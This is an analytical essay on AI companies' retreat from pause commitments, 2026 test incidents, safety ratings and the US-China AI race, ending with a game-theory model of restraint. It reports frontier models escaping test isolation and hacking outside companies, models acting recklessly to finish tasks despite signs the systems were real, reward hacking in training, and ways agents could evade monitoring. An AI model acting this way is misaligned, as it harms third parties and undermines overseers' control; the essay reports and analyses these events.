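In July 2024 two analysts, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted that AI companies would discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, they reasoned that training frontier models costs billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing firms that pay for it will not accept promises that reduce their returns. Even a company that started out caring about safety would have to behave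 like the others to keep its funding.

Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause 19 months later. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It will still delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. In both cases, there would be little risk of a less careful company overtaking it. Anthropic no longer makes a firm promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation people worry about most.

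Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it could not use the results to persuade others to act. Governments had done less than it had hoped. A single company could not achieve the strictest security Anthropic might need, against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

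In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the think tank GovAI, Williams and Freund write that they disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit that a promise was unrealistic than to retain one it would not follow. The old rule also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could trigger a pause. The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. But Williams and Freund worried that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

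Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on how one reads the earlier policy. A footnote allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent protections. In the 2023 version, this exception applied only in an extreme emergency, but a 2024 revision made it much broader. Anthropic also changed the policy openly, before it had faced the situation it was worried about. But most people had understood the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not correct them.

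OpenAI wrote in its safety framework in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

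Hermle and Leicht's forecast did well, although they set no deadline. It succeeded because it ignored the differences between companies, which also meant it could not have helped anyone choose which company to watch.

### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had also entered a second company's systems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three outside companies during tests (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other*, 2026), and it later found a fourth incident. In August, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported a similar incident at Meta. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three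 companies' systems in May. Until then, Google had been one of the few developers that had not disclosed a lapse, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

The companies differed in how they discovered these incidents and how the public found out. Hugging Face reported an attack by an unknown AI agent before OpenAI said its models were responsible. Other AI executives then demanded details, and Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman, now OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions while the company investigated. OpenAI published a technical report in August. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of its own tests. It later searched about 481 million and found nothing as serious apart from the fourth incident. Google informed the three companies its model had entered, but the public learned of it about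 four months later, when The Wall Street Journal first reported it, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026).

Google and Anthropic also described similar incidents differently. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google did not regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment, meaning conduct that goes against the developer's intentions. Google said the model had stopped once it determined that the systems were real. Anthropic at first said its own incidents were closer to operational failures. In September, after further study, it concluded that its models had been misaligned because they had disregarded evidence that they were attacking real systems and had acted recklessly to finish a task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the models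 believed. The models may have behaved differently, but anyone who counts admissions of misalignment will penalise the company that investigates itself most thoroughly.

### Accidents and decisions

The incidents at Google and Anthropic began with accidental errors in setting up tests, which left models connected to the internet when they should have been isolated. In the four Anthropic incidents, the tests told the models that they had no internet access. Like the clock error on Boeing's capsule, a wrong setting is weak evidence of whether a company is willing to take risks.

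Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately ran the models without their usual safeguards. They had a reason, since a test of what a model can do at its worst is not much use if a filter keeps stopping the model. But a company that removes one layer of protection needs to make sure the next one works, and neither company did. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said that missing safeguards and too little internal testing were potentially a factor in some of the incidents, though he did not say which.

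It would be reckless to continue after learning that the isolation could fail. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, resumed them with new rules for the firms that run them. It also moved 150 engineers to security work. OpenAI disclosed another escape in September and paused training for the second time in three months. Pausing was the careful response, but the second escape is harder to excuse than the first because OpenAI had been warned.

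Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident in which a model was connected to the internet deliberately rather than by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave an Anthropic model internet access during its own test, and the model took unauthorised actions there. Because the government chose to connect the model, the incident should not count against the company in the same way.

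METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR's tests began. In these runs, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, so it may learn to misbehave if cheating earns a reward. METR also found several ways an AI agent could have avoided OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI has since said, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), that it monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Leaving the runs unmonitored looks like a skipped precaution, but OpenAI had given two outside researchers deep access for three weeks, which a company trying to hide its weaknesses would probably not have done.

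The same month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), reported that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. They disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, but he considered that communication part of his job. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public evidence does not show who is right. Outsiders often learn about skipped precautions from employees, and the three researchers feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

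### Safety ratings as forecasts

Investors and officials may use the Future of Life Institute's index to predict incidents, although the institute did not design it for that. The December 2025 edition came out before every incident with a known date, so it can serve as a forecast. The table compares it with the July 2026 edition and with what companies had disclosed by early December 2026.

| Company | Place, December 2025 | Place, July 2026 (score) | Answered the 2026 survey | Model known to have entered outside systems in a company test |
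|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 1 | 1 (2.66) | Yes | Yes |
| **OpenAI** | 2 | 2 (2.28) | Yes | Yes |
| **Google DeepMind** | 3 | 3 (2.01) | Yes | Yes |
| **Meta** | 6 | 4 (1.32) | Yes | Yes |
| **Z.ai** | 5 | 5 (0.88) | Yes | No |
| **Alibaba** | 8 | 6 (0.87) | No | No |
| **xAI** | 4 | 7 (0.65) | No | No |
| **DeepSeek** | 7 | 8 (0.47) | No | No |
| **Mistral** | Not rated | 9 (0.33) | No | No |

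Low ratings did not predict which companies would have incidents. Each company that had an incident was paired with companies that had not, and in the December 2025 ranking it had the worse rating in only 2 of the 16 pairs. That is a discrimination score of 0.125, far worse than chance. In the July ranking, it had the worse rating in none of the 20 pairs. The July edition is not a real forecast, because several incidents had already happened, but the reviewers could not have known about them because they saw evidence only up to 3 June.

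The July result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the ranking were unrelated to the incidents, these four companies would fill the top four places once in 126 times. But the result doesn't show that the best-rated companies are the most dangerous.

The best-rated developers were more exposed to this kind of accident. A model can break into another company's systems only if it is good at hacking, and these developers have some of the most capable models. They also run more of the safety tests in which such an accident can happen. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests for dangerous capabilities and gave Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades for risk assessment.

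The companies also differed in how much they revealed. All four companies with known incidents answered the institute's survey, but only one of the other five did. A company that says little about itself loses marks and is also less likely to announce that its model has hacked someone. Boeing similarly benefited when NASA checked its software less closely than SpaceX's. Comparing the companies fairly would require knowing how many tests each one ran and how carefully it searched the records. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six test runs out of the roughly 141,000 records it searched, but nobody can compare rates without similar figures from the other companies.

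Nine companies are too few for even a perfect set of records to prove much. The incidents are also not independent. Developers use similar methods and sometimes hire the same testing firms, so a testing firm's mistake can cause incidents at several companies.

One could instead test the ratings against decisions, such as releasing a model without a safety report. The index would probably do better, but partly because it gives marks for publishing such information: ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work. Ratings of responsibility in other industries have the same weakness. The AI index is useful for finding out which companies have published plans and let outsiders test their models, but nobody has yet shown that it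 predicts which one will act recklessly.

### Calls to slow down

By the summer of 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had said they could support slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute noted that each wanted other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could check. None offered to stop first. On 12 September NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Amodei and Altman had called for a slowdown and that OpenAI would delay going public.

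Several companies also proposed more outside scrutiny. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body that would test models before release. OpenAI supported a bill in Congress to put outside evaluators inside the companies, Amodei wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees, and Musk suggested that rivals test each other's models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Rubio-Licht that outside tests could become a formality unless companies had to fix the problems testers found.

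These statements were weak evidence about what any company would do, because it is easy to call for a slowdown that depends on everybody else. Anthropic then acted on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

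In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments, and the delay does not bind its competitors. But an action can reveal something about a company's intentions even if it has little effect. Six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, although a less careful developer could probably make it once for the good publicity.

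Williams and Freund wrote that even before Anthropic abandoned its promise in February, they had thought the company was unlikely ever to pause. The delay proves them wrong if any voluntary delay in training counts as a pause, but if pausing means stopping until a dangerous model is safe, however long that takes, Anthropic has still not been tested.

### Are the companies really different?

The history strongly supports the view that competition makes these companies behave alike. OpenAI's founders feared a race, but the company started one by releasing ChatGPT. Google was cautious until it had a popular rival. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to be more careful, and their company became one of the leaders. The four developers with the best ratings have all retreated from promises to pause. If that view is right, forecasters should focus less on the character of chief executives and more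 on how close the nearest competitor is.

Some evidence also points to lasting differences between companies. Anthropic's rating in July was eight times Mistral's, and the top three companies kept their places between the two editions. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records for further incidents and published the unflattering result. xAI launched a frontier model without a safety report and stopped answering the institute's survey. Most of these differences in conduct concern what a company tells the public.

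The two views can both be true if companies differ mainly in precautions that require little sacrifice. Publishing a report or inviting outside testers takes some money and staff, and companies differ widely on these measures. A company that pauses while a rival continues could lose its position, and until November no leading developer had publicly chosen to delay training its next model without an incident prompting it.

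Anthropic made at least one other expensive choice when it gave up a US military contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its models. It objected to their use for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Even so, when journalists later asked about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used its system.

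## Which governments were expected to race on AI, and what have they done?

When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September 2026, the Trump administration objected that the United States could lose ground to its competitors, above all China. This objection depends on a forecast that China's leaders want AGI, are willing to give up some safety to get it first, and are determined to carry on even if the Americans slow down. People often argue for the first claim and assume the last. But if China would slow down whenever the United States did, its ambition would be no reason for the Americans to refuse.

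### The forecast that China will race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could follow soon after. He wrote that the first country to have superintelligence might gain a decisive military advantage, and that if the Chinese Communist Party recognized this, it would make an extraordinary effort to compete.

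Most of his evidence was about what China could do. Its factories had begun making fairly advanced chips despite American restrictions. In ten years it had added roughly as much electricity-generating capacity as the whole United States had, so it could power enormous data centres. It could also steal the necessary algorithms, because American AI companies had poor security. He offered much less evidence about what China's leaders intended, and by writing "if and when" he conceded that they might not have decided anything.

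Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stay well ahead, partly for safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his view that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since a country that is far ahead can give up some of its lead to make AI safe. They object that he assumed the American government would want to do so.

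In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was already racing towards AGI. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military.

The commission had good evidence that China was investing in AI and wanted it for its armed forces, but as the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out at the time, that is not evidence of a state effort to build AGI. A government can want better drones and more productive factories without believing that AGI is close. American analysts made a similar mistake in 1957, when they took Canada's reactors and engineers as signs that it would build a nuclear bomb.

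Aschenbrenner's warning about theft has held up better, though not perfectly. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Anthropic has reported large-scale "distillation attacks" by three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar attacks. Distillation copies a rival's results rather than stealing its code, and companies could do it without orders from the state. A California jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage for taking Google's documents about AI chips, but a judge later overturned that verdict, as The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* notes.

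### Reasons for doubt

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, calls the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "the most dangerous fiction". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He fears that the story could become true, because if Americans believe that China is racing, they will race too, and Chinese leaders may then decide that they must keep up.

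Rendall and colleagues broadly agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think that China, at least in public, neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Its public behavior could mislead, since a government planning a surprise would try to look harmless. But an AI sprint would be hard to hide completely because it would need a great many advanced chips and a lot of electricity.

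Belfield also listed researchers ceasing to publish as a warning sign. Anyone can download most leading Chinese models, and Chinese companies publish technical reports that describe real innovations, which points away from a sprint. There is some evidence of greater secrecy, as The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. That suggests a government protecting valuable knowledge, which it might do whether or not it was sprinting.

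Kyle Chan writes in the Brookings article that Chinese companies are instead competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. They get more out of scarce computing power with techniques such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Their free models have attracted users around the world, and derivatives of Chinese models have overtaken those of American ones on the Hugging Face platform. They are also building AI into cars, phones and robots, where China's cheap manufacturing is an advantage. Chan thinks Chinese developers talk less than Americans about AGI as a turning point in history, though he names the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions.

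This does not settle whether they are also in the American race. Chan himself writes that Chinese companies are "rushing to build world-class foundation models", the large general models that others adapt for particular uses. He also thinks American chip restrictions and a lack of money forced them to become efficient. A developer that wanted AGI but couldn't buy enough chips would work hard on efficiency too, so their efficiency is weak evidence about what they would do with more computing power. The government's choice to promote robots and factory software is better evidence, because it could have spent that money on larger models.

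### Who tells the race story

American technology companies stood to gain from the belief that China was racing. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race was effectively over if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies could not freely use copyrighted works. The copyright rule it wanted would have saved it a great deal of money. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote of the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

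Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues examined this lobbying in a 2026 paper that describes technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues draw on that paper to compare the companies to earlier groups that had special access to information and a private interest in exaggerating a foreign threat. The US Air Force during the missile gap is one example.

A forecaster's interests are a reason to check the forecast, but not to assume the opposite. OpenAI would have wanted the copyright rule even if China had been racing. Companies' incentives also differ. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, wants to sell to China, so it has reason to play the threat down. Ó hÉigeartaigh allows that some people who tell the race story believe it. His research helps explain why so many people in Washington came to share a belief that had little public evidence,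 but because it is about Americans, it cannot show what Chinese leaders want.

### What Chinese companies want

The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view comes from Chinese executives. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was the company's first goal. That September he said that AGI was certain but only a beginning, and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. He said AI would first learn from people, then act for them, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said in interviews since 2023 that his company exists to build AGI. Moonshot and Z.ai also say AGI is their goal.

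These statements suggest an interest in AGI. Wu's speech was partly advertising for his cloud-computing business, but Altman's speeches are partly advertising too, and few people doubt that OpenAI wants AGI. It would be inconsistent to take American executives at their word and dismiss Chinese ones. The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek than for Alibaba, because DeepSeek spent its early years on research and showed little interest in products.

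Chinese researchers are also trying to automate AI research. In July 2025 a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a system that ran 1,773 experiments by itself and found 106 new designs for part of a language model. The team compared this to a computer program's defeat of the world's best players of the board game Go, but the experiments used small models, so the comparison overstated the result. A university project also doesn't show that the Chinese government plans to automate AI research. American companies do similar work, and Rendall and colleagues think AI systems that write code already play a crucial role in building new AI systems. If either country succeeded, a race between them could become much faster.

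### What China's government wants

The Chinese government wanted to lead in AI before the current alarm, and its 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Some people translate this phrase as "artificial general intelligence", and citing it as proof of a race depends on that translation. But it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which ChatGPT already was.

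Later policy has concentrated on using AI. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Chinese leader Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance and practical applications. The government's "AI Plus" policy promotes AI in science, manufacturing, education and health care, and its latest five-year plan makes AI-driven machines such as robots a target industry. The Wire China's article contrasts these long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

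The state is also spending heavily. In 2024 it put 344 billion yuan into the third round of a fund for the chip industry, and in January 2025 it set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or roughly 8 billion dollars. Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan of its own, about 53 billion dollars, over three years from 2025. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced about 650 billion dollars of AI spending for 2026 alone, more than thirty times the yearly average of Alibaba's original plan. The American money is private and pays for many things besides AGI, so the comparison is better evidence of capability than of either government's aims.

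After the United States relaxed its export controls on Nvidia's powerful H200 chip, the Chinese government limited imports of it to protect domestic chipmakers. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described "a paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two or three years would probably have bought every chip it could get. China instead gave up computing power now to depend less on America later, which makes sense for a government preparing for a long competition.

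But a government's aims can change quickly. Xi met Liang, Wu's colleague Jack Ma and other technology founders in February 2025, so he presumably knows what they hope to build. If DeepSeek or Alibaba convinced him that AGI was close, he could direct money, power stations and chips towards it more easily than an American president could. Although there is little support for the forecast that China's government is already racing, it is much easier to defend the claim that it might start at short notice.

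### Which government said it was racing?

The American government has been more open about wanting to win. Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and in July 2025 his administration called its AI strategy *Winning the Race*. That November he ordered the launch of the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission uses AI to speed up scientific research and is not the AGI programme that the commission had asked for.

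In September 2026, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for a slowdown, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that America was ahead and would stay there. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China's foreign ministry called the American alarm fear-mongering. Neither government offered to slow down in response to the executives' calls.

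Trump's chip policy doesn't match his words well. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government fully committed to a race would be unlikely to have let its rival buy H200s. Trump may have wanted the sales revenue, or hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Anyone who had forecast American chip policy from the phrase "whoever wins AI, wins" would have been surprised.

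### The two governments start talking

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Former officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) that US officials would learn about China's progress and weaknesses from such talks. That is a good reason to hold them even if they produce no agreement, since American estimates of which countries would build nuclear weapons improved most where American diplomats could question the government.

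Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, held the first round of AI talks in September during trade negotiations in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed the talks on the 24th, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House then announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

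The two governments described even this agreement differently. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called it artificial intelligence throughout. The difference matters mainly because someone who read only the American announcement might have thought that China had officially adopted superintelligence as the subject of the talks.

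Nobody said which incidents would justify using the channel. This is a serious gap after a summer in which several American companies' models broke into outside systems. If a Chinese model broke into an American hospital's systems, officials in Washington would need to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

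The Chinese side apparently wanted to settle some of this at the next round, due by November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people involved in the negotiations as saying that there was too little time for details in September. It proposes defining what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then agreeing which incidents to report, how fast, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one. It also proposes that more countries take part.

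Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the US-China dialogue on superintelligence but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release. The dialogue involved no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

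### November 2026

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips for China. The rules also covered data centres in other countries where Chinese customers could rent computing power. The same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI supply chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokeswoman objected to "closed and exclusive" circles and called AI the common wealth of humanity, as Zeng (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

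The two leaders were friendlier in person. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always stay under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump named superintelligence as one subject on which the two countries should cooperate, but also used the wider summit to oppose global AI rules. He told NBC that both sides favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

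Bessent was more specific the next day, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human. Xinhua's account of the meeting, which Xiong (2026) republished in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, does not mention this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

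The pledge would be broader than the one Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also be very hard to check, because an inspector cannot easily tell whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. For now, the pledge is better evidence that both leaders want to look careful than that either has given anything up.

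It is unclear whether the separate exchange due in November took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri wrote in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that it was still scheduled for that month. He suggested that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi's conversation in Shenzhen was not a substitute for the exchange, because officials needed to work through the unresolved questions about the incident channel. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

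### Chinese suspicion of a slowdown

Some Chinese observers expect American proposals for a slowdown to be a way of containing China. If both countries stopped today, the United States would keep its lead, and it might use inspections to learn about Chinese technology. It has also spent years restricting China's access to chips, so a request to stop could look like a continuation of that policy.

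Amodei has argued for both a slowdown and tighter chip restrictions, which has given skeptics grounds for suspicion. He thinks the two are compatible because a larger American lead would leave more time to be careful. But a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the careful period would end before China caught up. Bessent had told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead, which is unlikely to have reassured Chinese officials.

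The suspicion is less convincing as a description of the US government's plans. Trump has rejected a slowdown, so he can hardly be using one to trap China. The people who want a slowdown are mostly company leaders and safety campaigners, and any limit would restrain American developers first because they are ahead. Anthropic delayed its own training run in November without asking China for anything, which would make little sense if the aim were to contain China.

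Congress might eventually provide a better test of these forecasts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
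| **MONITOR Act** | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not begin for 18 months, but it is the closest thing to a slowdown that the government could enforce on American companies. If Congress passed it without new demands on China, the containment theory would look much less plausible. If it also further restricted China's access to chips, the theory's supporters and critics could both cite it as evidence.

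### Which forecasts have been tested?

| Forecast | Tested by December 2026? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **China's government will sprint to AGI** | Partly, and there is little sign of a sprint | It keeps favouring adoption and domestic chips even when its own experts think AGI is close |
| **China will race even if the United States slows down** | No, because the United States has not slowed down | China accepts limits that others can check, or slows down in response |
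| **American talk of a race will push China into one** | No | China's effort stays steady despite the talk, or jumps for reasons unconnected with it |
| **American slowdown proposals are meant to contain China** | No, because the US government has not made one | Washington restrains its own companies without seeking one-sided limits on China |
| **The US government will have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028** | Not yet due | Private companies still control AGI development at the end of 2028 |

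The last forecast, also Aschenbrenner's, is much easier to score than his forecast about China, because it has a deadline and people will be able to see whether the government has taken over. His forecast about China begins only when the Communist Party "wakes up", so if China never races on AI, he can say that this condition hasn't been met yet.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning is also hard to test. If China began a huge state AGI programme in 2027, Aschenbrenner's supporters would say they had always expected it, while Ó hÉigeartaigh's would say the Americans had provoked it. The timing would help a little, because a programme that closely followed a new American one would fit the warning better than one that followed a breakthrough at DeepSeek. But China's leaders would probably call their decision a response to America in either case, and historians might have to wait decades for records of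 their private discussions.

The most important forecast in the slowdown debate is about what China would do if the United States held back, and American policy has so far prevented anyone from testing it. Anthropic's six-week delay did not test it, because the company's American competitors kept going. China has sometimes declined to match a rival's build-up, as with its early nuclear arsenal, but it has expanded that arsenal rapidly since 2020, which shows that such restraint can end.

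## How sure must one be before acting on such a forecast?

American officials have to decide whether to slow down without knowing whether China would keep racing. Two officials who both put the chance of that at one in three could still reach opposite decisions, because the right choice also depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### A game with two choices

In a hypothetical case, a country called Home and its rival each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives Home's payoffs.

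| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Home restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **Home races** | 2 | 1 |

Home does best when both sides hold back, because neither takes extra risks. Racing alone puts Home ahead but makes an accident more likely. Home does worst when it holds back while the rival races.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival races. If Home restrains, it gets 3 with probability 1 − *p* and 0 with probability *p*, an average of 3 − 3*p*. If Home races, it gets 2 with probability 1 − *p* and 1 with probability *p*, an average of 2 − *p*. Restraint has the higher average when *p* is below 1/2. The threshold is 1/2 because restraint makes Home 1 point better off than racing if the rival restrains and 1 point worse off if the rival races.

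Now suppose that the winner of a race could dominate a country that held back, so restraining alone is worth −4 instead of 0. Restraint still gains Home 1 point if the rival restrains, but it loses 5 if the rival races, because Home gets −4 instead of 1. Home should restrain only if the rival is more than five times as likely to restrain as to race, so the threshold falls to 1/6.

Finally, suppose that a race between the two would cause an accident that hurt everyone, so both racing is also worth −4. Home then gets −4 whatever it does if the rival races, but is still 1 point better off restraining if the rival restrains. Restraint is therefore better at every *p* below 1.

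| Version of the game | Gain from restraint if the rival restrains | Loss from restraint if the rival races | Restrain if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original payoffs** | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Restraining alone is worth −4** | 1 | 5 | 1/6 |
| **Both racing is worth −4 too** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. An official who puts the chance that the rival will race at one in three should show restraint in the first and third versions and race in the second. People who seem to disagree about China's intentions may actually disagree about accidents.

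All three results assume that Home prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, Home would never do better by restraining. The original game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both race than when neither does.

A philosophy teacher's 2026 post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out how dangerous AI must be for mutual restraint to be better than racing alone. If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the chance of disaster must be above 10 per cent. If the two are equally large, the threshold is 50 per cent. A commenter pointed out that some leaders might value winning enormously because superintelligence could save them from ageing and death, which would raise the threshold.

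A bigger disaster does not always make restraint more attractive. In the third version, changing both −4s to −400 does not change the threshold, because Home can't prevent the accident once the rival races. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which waiting never makes a global catastrophe less likely, and finds that even the prospect of an enormous disaster does not deter anyone from building AGI. Restraint is worth more in Home's game than in that model because both sides might hold back.

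### How fear spreads

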